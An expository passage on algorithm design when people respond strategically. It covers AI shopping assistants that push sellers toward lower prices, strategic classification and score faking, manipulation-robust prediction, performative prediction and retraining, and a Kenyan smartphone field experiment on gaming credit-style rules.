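The obvious algorithm recommends the product whenever its value is at least the price. No other rule is better for the buyer once the price is set, but this one gives the seller little reason to charge less. If the seller's cost were known, the algorithm could instead recommend the product only when its price equaled that cost and its value was at least as high. The seller would then sell at cost, and the buyer would get the whole gain from trade. But if the true cost were slightly above that price, all trade would stop.

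When the algorithm knows only how costs are distributed, the best rule is to recommend a product much less often as its price rises. Suppose costs and values are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ichihashi and Smolin find that the algorithm should recommend a product at price $p$ only if its value is at least $4p-1$.

| Price | Lowest value recommended | Chance of a sale | Chance under the obvious rule |
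|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

At a price of 0.40, the algorithm does not recommend products worth between 0.40 and 0.60, even though the buyer would gain from them. At 0.30, it recommends products worth between 0.20 and 0.30, on which the buyer loses. The two rules agree at a price of one third. Both kinds of mistake give the seller more reason to lower the price, because raising it by 0.01 reduces sales by four percentage points, compared with one under the obvious rule.

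A seller with a cost of 0.2 would charge 0.60 under the obvious rule but charges 0.35 under this one. Averaged over all costs and values, the buyer's gain doubles from 1/24 to 1/12, while the seller's profit halves from 1/12 to 1/24. Their combined gain stays at 1/8, and the maximum possible is 1/6. The buyer is willing to follow the recommendations because a product recommended at price $p$ is worth $2p$ to the buyer on average.

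### Finding the best rule

For a given chance of a sale, the seller does not care at which values the algorithm recommends buying, while the buyer wants it to recommend buying at the highest ones. The designer can therefore consider only rules that recommend buying at every value above some threshold, which may depend on the price. Each price then gives the seller a particular chance of a sale. This makes the designer's task a screening problem, in which the designer offers a menu of prices and chances of a sale, and the seller picks from it based on something only the seller knows. Ichihashi and Smolin adapt a solution from Baron and Myerson's 1982 work on regulating a monopolist with unknown costs.

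A low-cost seller can always copy the price of a higher-cost one. If the algorithm lets sellers with cost $c$ sell more often, it must therefore leave more profit to every seller with a lower cost. Let $F(c)$ be the share of sellers with costs below $c$, and $f(c)$ the density of costs at $c$. After subtracting the profit that sellers must keep, the buyer's average gain is

$$\mathbf E\bigl[(v-\gamma(c))\,\mathbf 1[\text{trade}]\bigr],\qquad \gamma(c)=c+\frac{F(c)}{f(c)}.$$

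The quantity $\gamma(c)$ is called the virtual cost. The buyer does best if trade happens exactly when the product's value is at least the virtual cost, provided that $\gamma$ rises with $c$. To achieve this, the algorithm recommends the product when the price is no higher than a "pseudo value",

$$y(v)=\mathbf E\bigl[\gamma^{-1}(\tilde v)\mid \tilde v\ge v\bigr],$$

where $\tilde v$ is a random draw from the distribution of values. In the example, $\gamma(c)=2c$ and $y(v)=(1+v)/4$. The pseudo value is above the true value for cheap products and below it for valuable ones, which produces both kinds of mistake.

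By the same calculation, the 100 buyers should not try to buy in state H as well. In H, each of the first 50 units costs the seller 6, whoever buys it. Suppose $n$ of the buyers, at most 50, also agreed to pay 6 to cover that cost. The seller could then charge 6 in L too and earn $6n$, so the lower price would have to earn the seller at least $6n$ there. Each sale in H would therefore cost the buyers 12 (6 for production and 6 in higher payments in L) for a good worth 10. Their combined gain would be at most $200-n$ per period, which is largest at $n=0$.

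### When the seller learns about the buyer

Sellers often have some information about what a product is worth to a particular customer. In Ichihashi and Smolin's model, this information divides the market into segments, and the seller can charge a different price in each. They assume that the algorithm also knows the segment and adjusts its rule to it. Their Proposition 3 shows that the same trades take place as before. Each seller's expected price and profit stay the same, and so does the buyer's average gain.

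This happens because the virtual cost depends only on the distribution of costs, so learning about values does not change which trades are best for the buyer. These trades determine how much profit each seller must keep, and the buyer gets the rest.

Suppose the seller in the example knows the value exactly. The algorithm then recommends the product only if the price is at most half the value. A seller with a cost of 0.2 charges $v/2$ whenever the value is at least 0.4, so its average price is still 0.35. A buyer who values the product at 0.4 now pays 0.20 instead of 0.35, and one who values it at 1 pays 0.50. Under the obvious rule, an informed seller could charge each buyer the full value, so buyers would gain nothing from the purchase.

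Finer segments therefore spread prices out. They also make buyers' gains more equal if each segment is a single value or a range of neighbouring values. Other divisions can have the opposite effect, for instance if the highest-value buyers pay a lower price because they share a segment with low-value ones. With several competing sellers, average prices and total gains still do not depend on the segments, but gains may become less equal.

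### Who keeps the buyer to the rule?

A buyer who could see the product's true value would ignore some of these recommendations. Ichihashi and Smolin show that their algorithm, by controlling what the buyer knows, achieves the same result as a buyer who sees the value and makes binding promises about what to buy and pay. A buyer who sees only "recommended at 0.30" expects a value of 0.60 and buys without knowing whether the actual value is below the price. If the buyer can see the value of any recommended product, the designer can restore the result by telling the seller the value too. The algorithm then recommends the product only at prices below its value, so the buyer has no reason to ignore the recommendation.

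Whether the buyer can find the product without help matters more. Suppose values are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone knows that the cost is zero. If the algorithm controls access to the product, the seller has to charge zero and the buyer gains 1/2 on average. If the buyer can purchase without a recommendation, the algorithm can discourage a purchase only through the information it provides. At a price $p$ below 1/2, the most it can do is tell the buyer whether the value is below $2p$. If it is, the product is worth only $p$ on average, so the buyer has no reason to buy. The seller can still guarantee itself a profit of 1/8 by charging 1/4, so the buyer's gain falls to 3/8. This problem does not arise in the earlier example with uncertain costs, because a product that the algorithm does not recommend is worth less than its price on average.

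The 100 buyers know that the good is worth at least 4, so no information from an algorithm would make them refuse it at a price of 3. To keep to their cut-off of 1, they would need a program that hid the offer or blocked the purchase.

The program's operator might give in to the same temptation. An engineer who checked past recommendations would find that the program had recommended products worth 0.25 at a price of 0.30 and failed to recommend products worth 0.50 at a price of 0.40. Correcting these mistakes would raise the buyer's average gain from 0.083 to about 0.099 while prices stayed the same, counting only sellers who were already making sales. Once sellers adjusted to the corrected rule, the gain would fall to 0.042. Automatic retraining would have the same effect if it judged each recommendation by whether the purchase was worthwhile.

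The operator may also favor the seller over the buyer. Ichihashi and Smolin focus on the buyer because AI assistants currently get most of their revenue from users, but they also find the best algorithm for the seller. It recommends so many low-value products that the buyer only breaks even on average. In the uniform example, the seller would get the entire 1/6, and prices would be the same as under the obvious rule, so nobody could tell the two apart by looking at prices.

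### How much must each side know?

The best algorithm depends on the distribution of sellers' costs, which a designer may get wrong. If every cost in the uniform example rises by 0.2 but the designer keeps the old rule, the buyer's average gain falls from 0.083 to 0.036. A rule designed for the new costs would give 0.043, and the obvious rule only 0.021. The outdated rule is still better for the buyer than the obvious one, but a rule that accepts only a price equal to the old cost would end all trade.

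Sellers need to know how their sales depend on the price, but they do not have to see the algorithm. If they wrongly believed the obvious rule was in use, they would all charge at least 0.5, and the best algorithm would recommend nothing. They could discover the mistake by trying lower prices, as long as the rule stayed fixed meanwhile.

In the trap market, the buyers lose little at first while they wait for the seller to discover the cut-off. When they all refuse a price of 3.99 in L, they give up a total gain of 1, while the seller gives up 399. At a price of 2, each side gives up 200. At 1.5, the buyers give up 250 and the seller 150, so a seller who doubted the buyers' commitment might hold out at that price to see whether they would give in.

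## What changes when the people being classified supply the data?

A university that admits students by a published formula deals with thousands of senders instead of one seller. Each applicant knows more about their own ability than the university does, and some features in the formula are easy to change. No single applicant can shift the formula, so unlike the seller, who charges a trap price, none has a reason to accept a loss to distort the university's data. But if many applicants adjust their features to suit the formula, those features no longer indicate ability as they did when the university collected its data.

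*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the number of books in a family's home. That number predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. Parents who know the office uses it can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

In their model, the receiver has honest past examples and publishes a classifier $f$. The sender sees $f$ and may then change their features from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. The receiver wants to make the decision that suits the original features, so its payoff is

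$$\Pr\bigl[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\bigr],$$

where $h(x)$ is the right decision and $\Delta(x)$ stands for the features the sender shows after responding to $f$. The receiver moves first and keeps to its rule, like the buyers who commit to a cut-off of 1.

### A cut-off ten points too high

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the university wants to admit everyone with at least 50. Admission adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and each faked point subtracts 0.1. (Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as $+1$ and rejection as $-1$, so acceptance is worth 2 in their version.) An applicant will therefore fake up to 10 points. If the university sets the cut-off at 50, applicants with true scores between 40 and 50 will fake enough points to get in, and the university will wrongly admit 10% of all applicants.

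A cut-off of 60 fixes this. Everyone with a true score above 50 can now reach it at a cost below 1, and nobody below 50 can. An applicant at exactly 50 is indifferent and, in the model, doesn't move.

The decisions are now right, but only because qualified applicants fake too. Those with true scores between 50 and 60 lose 0.5 on average by faking to get the admission the university already wanted to give them. The university would reject an applicant with a true score of 55 who refused to fake.

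A lottery can avoid this waste. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to classifiers that accept people with some probability. Suppose the chance of admission rises steadily from 0 at a score of 45 to 1 at a score of 55. Each extra point adds 0.1 to the chance of admission and costs 0.1 to fake, so nobody gains by faking. But the university then makes the wrong decision for 2.5% of applicants, all with scores close to 50.

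This lottery depends heavily on the university's commitment to it. Since nobody fakes, the university can see who has 50 points or more, and would do better that year by admitting only those people. If applicants expected that, they would start faking again.

### Which costs make the problem easy?

Real applications have many features, and the difficulty of finding the best classifier depends on what it costs to move between them. Hardt and colleagues solve the problem for separable costs, which have the form

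$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}.$$

In the book example, a family that has 50 books and wants to show 100 pays for the extra 50, while a family that wants to show fewer than it has pays nothing. Here $c_1(x)$ is the value of what the applicant already has, and $c_2(y)$ is the price of the features they want to show.

With such costs, an applicant who has to change will aim for the acceptable set of features with the lowest price. If that price is $t$ and acceptance is worth 1, an applicant gets in exactly when $c_1(x)>t-1$. Every classifier, however complicated, therefore works like a single cut-off on $c_1$, so the university needs to find only one number. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy, even if the true rule $h$ is too complicated to learn efficiently.

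A larger hypothesis class therefore doesn't help the university here, whereas buyers facing the trap price needed a second cut-off. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) expresses this through a version of the VC dimension that accounts for applicants' responses and is at most 2 when costs are separable. The best possible accuracy may still be low, for example if the qualified applicants are the ones with a middling $c_1$, because no rule can admit them without also admitting those with a higher $c_1$.

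*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* also points out that separable costs imply, implausibly, that at least one of any two applicants can imitate the other at no cost. If one has excellent grades and no work experience, and the other has poor grades and ten years of experience, neither could plausibly acquire the other's record at no cost.

For general cost functions, finding the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Each set of features the university accepts also lets in everyone who can easily reach it, so the university has to choose a combination of sets that qualified applicants can reach but others can't. The number of combinations doubles with each additional set. Hardt and colleagues show that even getting very close to the best accuracy is hard in general. A cost function built from $k$ separable ones is of intermediate difficulty,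 because the amount of data their algorithm needs grows moderately with $k$ but its running time can grow exponentially.

They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed, for example, that a spammer loses revenue by removing a link to malicious software. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when there was a little gaming and the assumed costs had substantial errors. But the spammers' responses came from the assumed cost model, so the test does not show how real spammers would react.

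### When some people can fake more cheaply

The cut-off of 60 works because every applicant can fake the same number of points. Suppose half of them pay only 0.05 per point, perhaps because they can afford a better coach, and so can fake up to 20 points. At a cut-off of 60, these applicants get in with true scores as low as 40. At a cut-off of 70, they get in only if they are qualified, but the other half now need a true score of 60.

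With a cut-off anywhere between 60 and 70, the university makes the wrong decision for 5% of all applicants. Moving the cut-off within this range only changes the kind of mistake. At 60, all the mistakes are unqualified applicants being admitted, and at 70, they are all qualified applicants being rejected. Separate cut-offs for applicants who find faking easy and those who find it hard would remove the errors, but the university cannot tell the two groups apart.

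In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) conclude that when people differ in this way, a decision should give a feature less weight than the best statistical fit would.

The following example uses a scholarship to show why. A university wants each student's award to equal the student's true score, which has a variance of 50 points squared, and pays $a+w\times\text{score}$. Half of the students cannot fake. The other half add $20w$ points, because a larger weight makes faking more worthwhile. Being able to fake is unrelated to the true score. If the university sets $a$ to allow for the average amount of faking, its mean squared error is

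$$L(w)=50(1-w)^2+100w^4.$$

The first term is the loss from giving true differences between students too little weight, and the second is the loss from rewarding fakers more than equally able students who cannot fake.

| How the university chooses the weight | Weight | Points added by those who fake | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to honest data | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Best fit to the data that this weight produces | 0.59 | 11.8 | 20.5 |
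| Lowest error, allowing for faking | 0.50 | 10 | 18.75 |
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The best fit to honest data does worse than ignoring the score. A weight of 0.59 makes the best use of the scores the university sees, so a slightly smaller weight would do almost no harm if those scores stayed the same. But a smaller weight reduces the gap between those who fake and those who can't, which makes the scores more informative. The university therefore gains by going below 0.59.

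Lowering the weight on the scores to 0.50 makes them more reliable, so the weight that fits them best is then 0.67. This creates a temptation to raise the weight again. Frankel and Kartik apply this to college admissions. Each college would tend to make full use of the test scores it sees, which would make admissions less accurate.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, information is lost because people respond differently to the same incentive. If every student faked by the same amount, the university could subtract it and lose nothing. They suggest that, with several features, the most manipulable ones should lose the most weight. For example, if the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to change than the share of available credit in use, a credit score should rely relatively more on the history. Their exact results are for linear rules like the one in this example.

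### Does retraining find the best rule?

Many organisations deal with gaming by refitting their rule whenever its predictions deteriorate. In the scholarship example, if the last weight was $w$, the best fit to the new data is

$$w_{\text{next}}=\frac{50}{50+100w^2}=\frac{1}{1+2w^2}.$$

A university that starts with honest data would use weights of 1, 0.33, 0.82, 0.43, 0.73, 0.48 and 0.68 in the first seven rounds. Each low weight makes the scores more reliable, so the university raises the weight in the next round, and the faking returns. The swings slowly shrink, and the weight settles at 0.59.

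Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave this kind of problem a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a rule $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss from a prediction. They distinguish two kinds of rule:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbf E_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z,\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{best}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbf E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

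A stable rule is the best fit to the data people supply in response to it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The best rule has the lowest loss once people have responded to it. In the scholarship example, the stable weight is 0.59 and the best weight is 0.50. Retraining cannot find the best weight, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how a new weight would change them.

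Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable rule if people respond weakly enough to changes in the rule, compared with how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. Under similar conditions, the stable rule is also close to the best one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places strategic classification within this framework, so the NP-hardness result of Hardt and colleagues implies that finding the best performative rule can be computationally infeasible.

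If people respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. In the scholarship example, it settles as long as those who can fake add less than about $28w$ points. If they add $40w$, the weights end up alternating between 0.85 and 0.15. Before each switch to 0.85, the university sees a mean squared error of 7.3 on its latest data, but the error rises to 213 once students respond. The best fixed weight would be about 0.34, with an error of 27.

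Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, find the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 people and three features. Half of the people can manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary regression has an error of 0.25 on honest data and 4,198 in use. After a thousand rounds of retraining, the error in use still alternates between about 8,400 and 1,100. A rule that anticipates manipulation has an error of 6.9. They chose a case in which manipulation matters a great deal, so the results illustrate what can go wrong but are little evidence of how often it does.

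### Misreporting to a program that is on your side

People can misstate some features just by giving a false answer. Björkegren and colleagues mention a case from Indonesia in an early version of their work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). After a census included a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16% in a later survey to look poorer. The respondents wanted something that the government did not want to give them.

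Eliaz and Spiegler show in *The Model Selection Curse* (2019) that people may have a reason to give a program false answers even when they want it to predict accurately. This can happen if the program uses data about other people to choose which variables to keep. Many programs, including those that use LASSO, do this to avoid overfitting. LASSO is a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and drops variables that add too little to the prediction.

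The following example uses the same idea but is not theirs. A fitness app sets a weekly running target and asks whether the user cycles to work. The right target is 10 km for users who don't and 11 km for those who do. Data on other users give the app the exact target for non-cyclists. Its estimate for cyclists is 11.2 km in 95% of samples and 7.2 km in the rest, which averages to the correct 11 km. The app uses the answer only if the two estimates differ by at least 2 km, and otherwise gives everyone the same target.

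The answer then matters only in the 5% of samples that are badly wrong. In those cases, a cyclist who answers truthfully gets a target of 7.2 km, 3.8 km too low, while one who denies cycling gets 10 km, only 1 km too low. Cyclists therefore do better by lying, even though they and the app want the same thing.

If the app used every answer, a truthful cyclist would do better than one who lied, with an average squared error of 0.76 instead of 1. The selection step creates the problem because the answer then counts only when the estimated effect is large, and here the estimate is large only by mistake. This resembles the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the prize.

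To act on this reasoning, a person would have to know how the program selects variables and which way it tends to err. Few users of a fitness app know either, so the curse seems more relevant to firms or advisers who often deal with the same program. Still, the curse shows that sharing the program's goal does not guarantee honest data.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues designed a rule to anticipate manipulation and tested it on people who had a real incentive to manipulate it. They recruited 1,557 Kenyan adults with smartphones through the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them each week. The app imitated digital lenders, which use such data to set credit limits. These lenders have reason to worry about manipulation, since one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to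 work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

In the first of the experiment's two main stages, the app paid some participants for a single randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Other participants received no such incentive and served as a baseline. By comparing the two groups, Björkegren and colleagues estimated how hard it was for people to change each behaviour.

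They assumed that the cost rises with the square of the change, so $n$ extra actions cost $\tfrac12cn^2$. A person who earns $b$ cents for each extra action will then add $b/c$ of them. The last column of the table applies this formula to a typical participant.

| Behaviour in a week | Estimated $c$ | Extra actions if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
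| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Unanswered calls made | 1.91 | 0.5 |

Participants could barely change more complex measures, such as the average length of their calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to manipulate their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained only a small part of this difference, since people with advanced skills found it 9% easier on average.

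In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. It actually paid a smooth amount based on at most three behaviours. Some participants faced an ordinary rule fitted with LASSO, and others faced one that anticipated manipulation by minimising

$$\mathbf E\Bigl[\bigl(y-\alpha-\beta'(x+C^{-1}\beta)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $y$ is the payment that the person's characteristics call for, $x$ is the person's natural behaviour, $\beta$ contains the rewards, and $C$ contains the manipulation costs. The term $C^{-1}\beta$ is therefore the predicted change in behaviour.

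For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and paid 0.07 cents for each text received. The manipulation-aware rule paid slightly less for each call (0.54 cents) and deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It dropped the payment for texts received and instead deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that is harder to manipulate.

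### What disclosure did to the predictions

Björkegren and colleagues also varied what participants knew. Some saw only the target, such as high income. Others saw the exact reward for each behaviour and could use a calculator to see what they would earn. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid, combined across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

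| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour, no incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The manipulation-aware rule fits natural behaviour slightly worse than the ordinary rule because it gives up some accuracy to discourage gaming. Once participants knew the rules, its error was 11% lower, a statistically significant difference ($p=0.021$). When the rules were secret, the difference was small and uncertain ($p=0.089$).

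Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed manipulation-aware rule would raise an organisation's error by only 9.3%. Part of this advantage comes from using the ordinary rule as the baseline, since disclosing the manipulation-aware rule raises its error by about 11% compared with keeping it secret.

The result for income alone is much weaker. With the rules disclosed, the error was $3.68 for the ordinary rule and $3.48 for the manipulation-aware one. These figures rest on only 90 and 74 weekly observations, and the difference could easily be chance ($p=0.495$). Phone use also predicted income poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation. That figure roughly implies that paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about $3.62, which is statistically indistinguishable from the error of either disclosed rule.

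The combined result may also overstate the benefit in a typical application. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they chose characteristics partly by whether the two rules differed enough for each one. This criterion was not in their original plan, and they acknowledge that it favours cases more sensitive to manipulation.

The experiment supports Frankel and Kartik's explanation of why manipulation makes data less informative. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody manipulated. Much of the benefit of anticipating manipulation therefore came from allowing for how much people differ in gaming ability.

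They also used simulations based on the Kenyan data to compare their method with two common alternatives, excluding the most manipulable behaviours and retraining. Excluding those behaviours threw away useful information, and in some cases left nothing predictive enough to use. Retraining came close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds but then got worse, and for predicting intelligence it eventually did worse than the original rule.

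### Do people game rules as well as the theory assumes?

When participants had to guess the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in the behaviours those rules rewarded or penalised went in the wrong direction. For example, people who wanted to look like high earners tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, when the ordinary rule rewarded the opposite. When participants could see the rule, about 75% of the changes went in the right direction, but most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

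Even with full information, people did less damage to the ordinary rules than the model predicted, producing an error of $4.64 instead of $7.78. For the manipulation-aware rules, the error was $4.13, close to the predicted $4.02. The model was therefore better at predicting which type of rule would have the lower error than at predicting how large the other's error would be. People also seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, although the data on penalties are sparse.

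A receiver who expects too much gaming can do harm. In the admissions example, suppose only a fraction $q$ of the applicants who would gain by faking actually do it. A cut-off of 50 then wrongly admits $10q\%$ of all applicants, while a cut-off of 60 wrongly rejects $10(1-q)\%$, all of them qualified people who didn't fake. The higher cut-off makes fewer mistakes only if $q$ is above one half, and no cut-off in between does better than both. If the university keeps its formula secret and applicants guess as badly as the Kenyan participants did, the uncorrected cut-off of 50 may well be more accurate.

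Keeping a formula secret is also risky, because it can leak or people can work it out from past decisions. The cut-off would then suddenly be ten points too low. Hardt and colleagues add that the law sometimes requires organisations to disclose how they make decisions.

To correct for gaming, a designer needs at least a rough idea of what gaming costs people. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, when the rules for predicting income were disclosed, the one based on the guesses had a predicted error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for an ordinary rule and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference. Rough estimates may therefore be useful where a field experiment is too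 expensive, although two simulated cases are not much evidence.

### Features that are worth changing

All these corrections treat a change in someone's features as a distortion. That is right for unread books, but studying for an exam can make a student better at the subject. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* describes work by Kleinberg and Raghavan and by Milli and others on rules that use only features that causally affect the outcome, so people who try to satisfy the rule also improve the outcome.

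Suppose applicants can raise their scores only by studying, at the same cost of 0.1 per point, and each point gained reflects a real gain in ability. With a cut-off of 50, applicants who start between 40 and 50 study until they reach it, and the university is right to admit them because they are now qualified. Raising the cut-off to 60 would exclude these applicants and make those who start between 50 and 60 study to get in, even though they are already qualified. Under the original model, admitting the applicants who studied to reach 50 would still count as a mistake, because the correct decision depends on an applicant's features before any change.

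Using only causal features discards useful information, because many good predictors are not causes. A university that ignores the number of books in an applicant's home may lose information about the family that no exam measures. Many features are also only partly causal. A coach may teach a student some mathematics and some tricks for passing the test, and the university cannot tell from the score alone how much of each the student learned.
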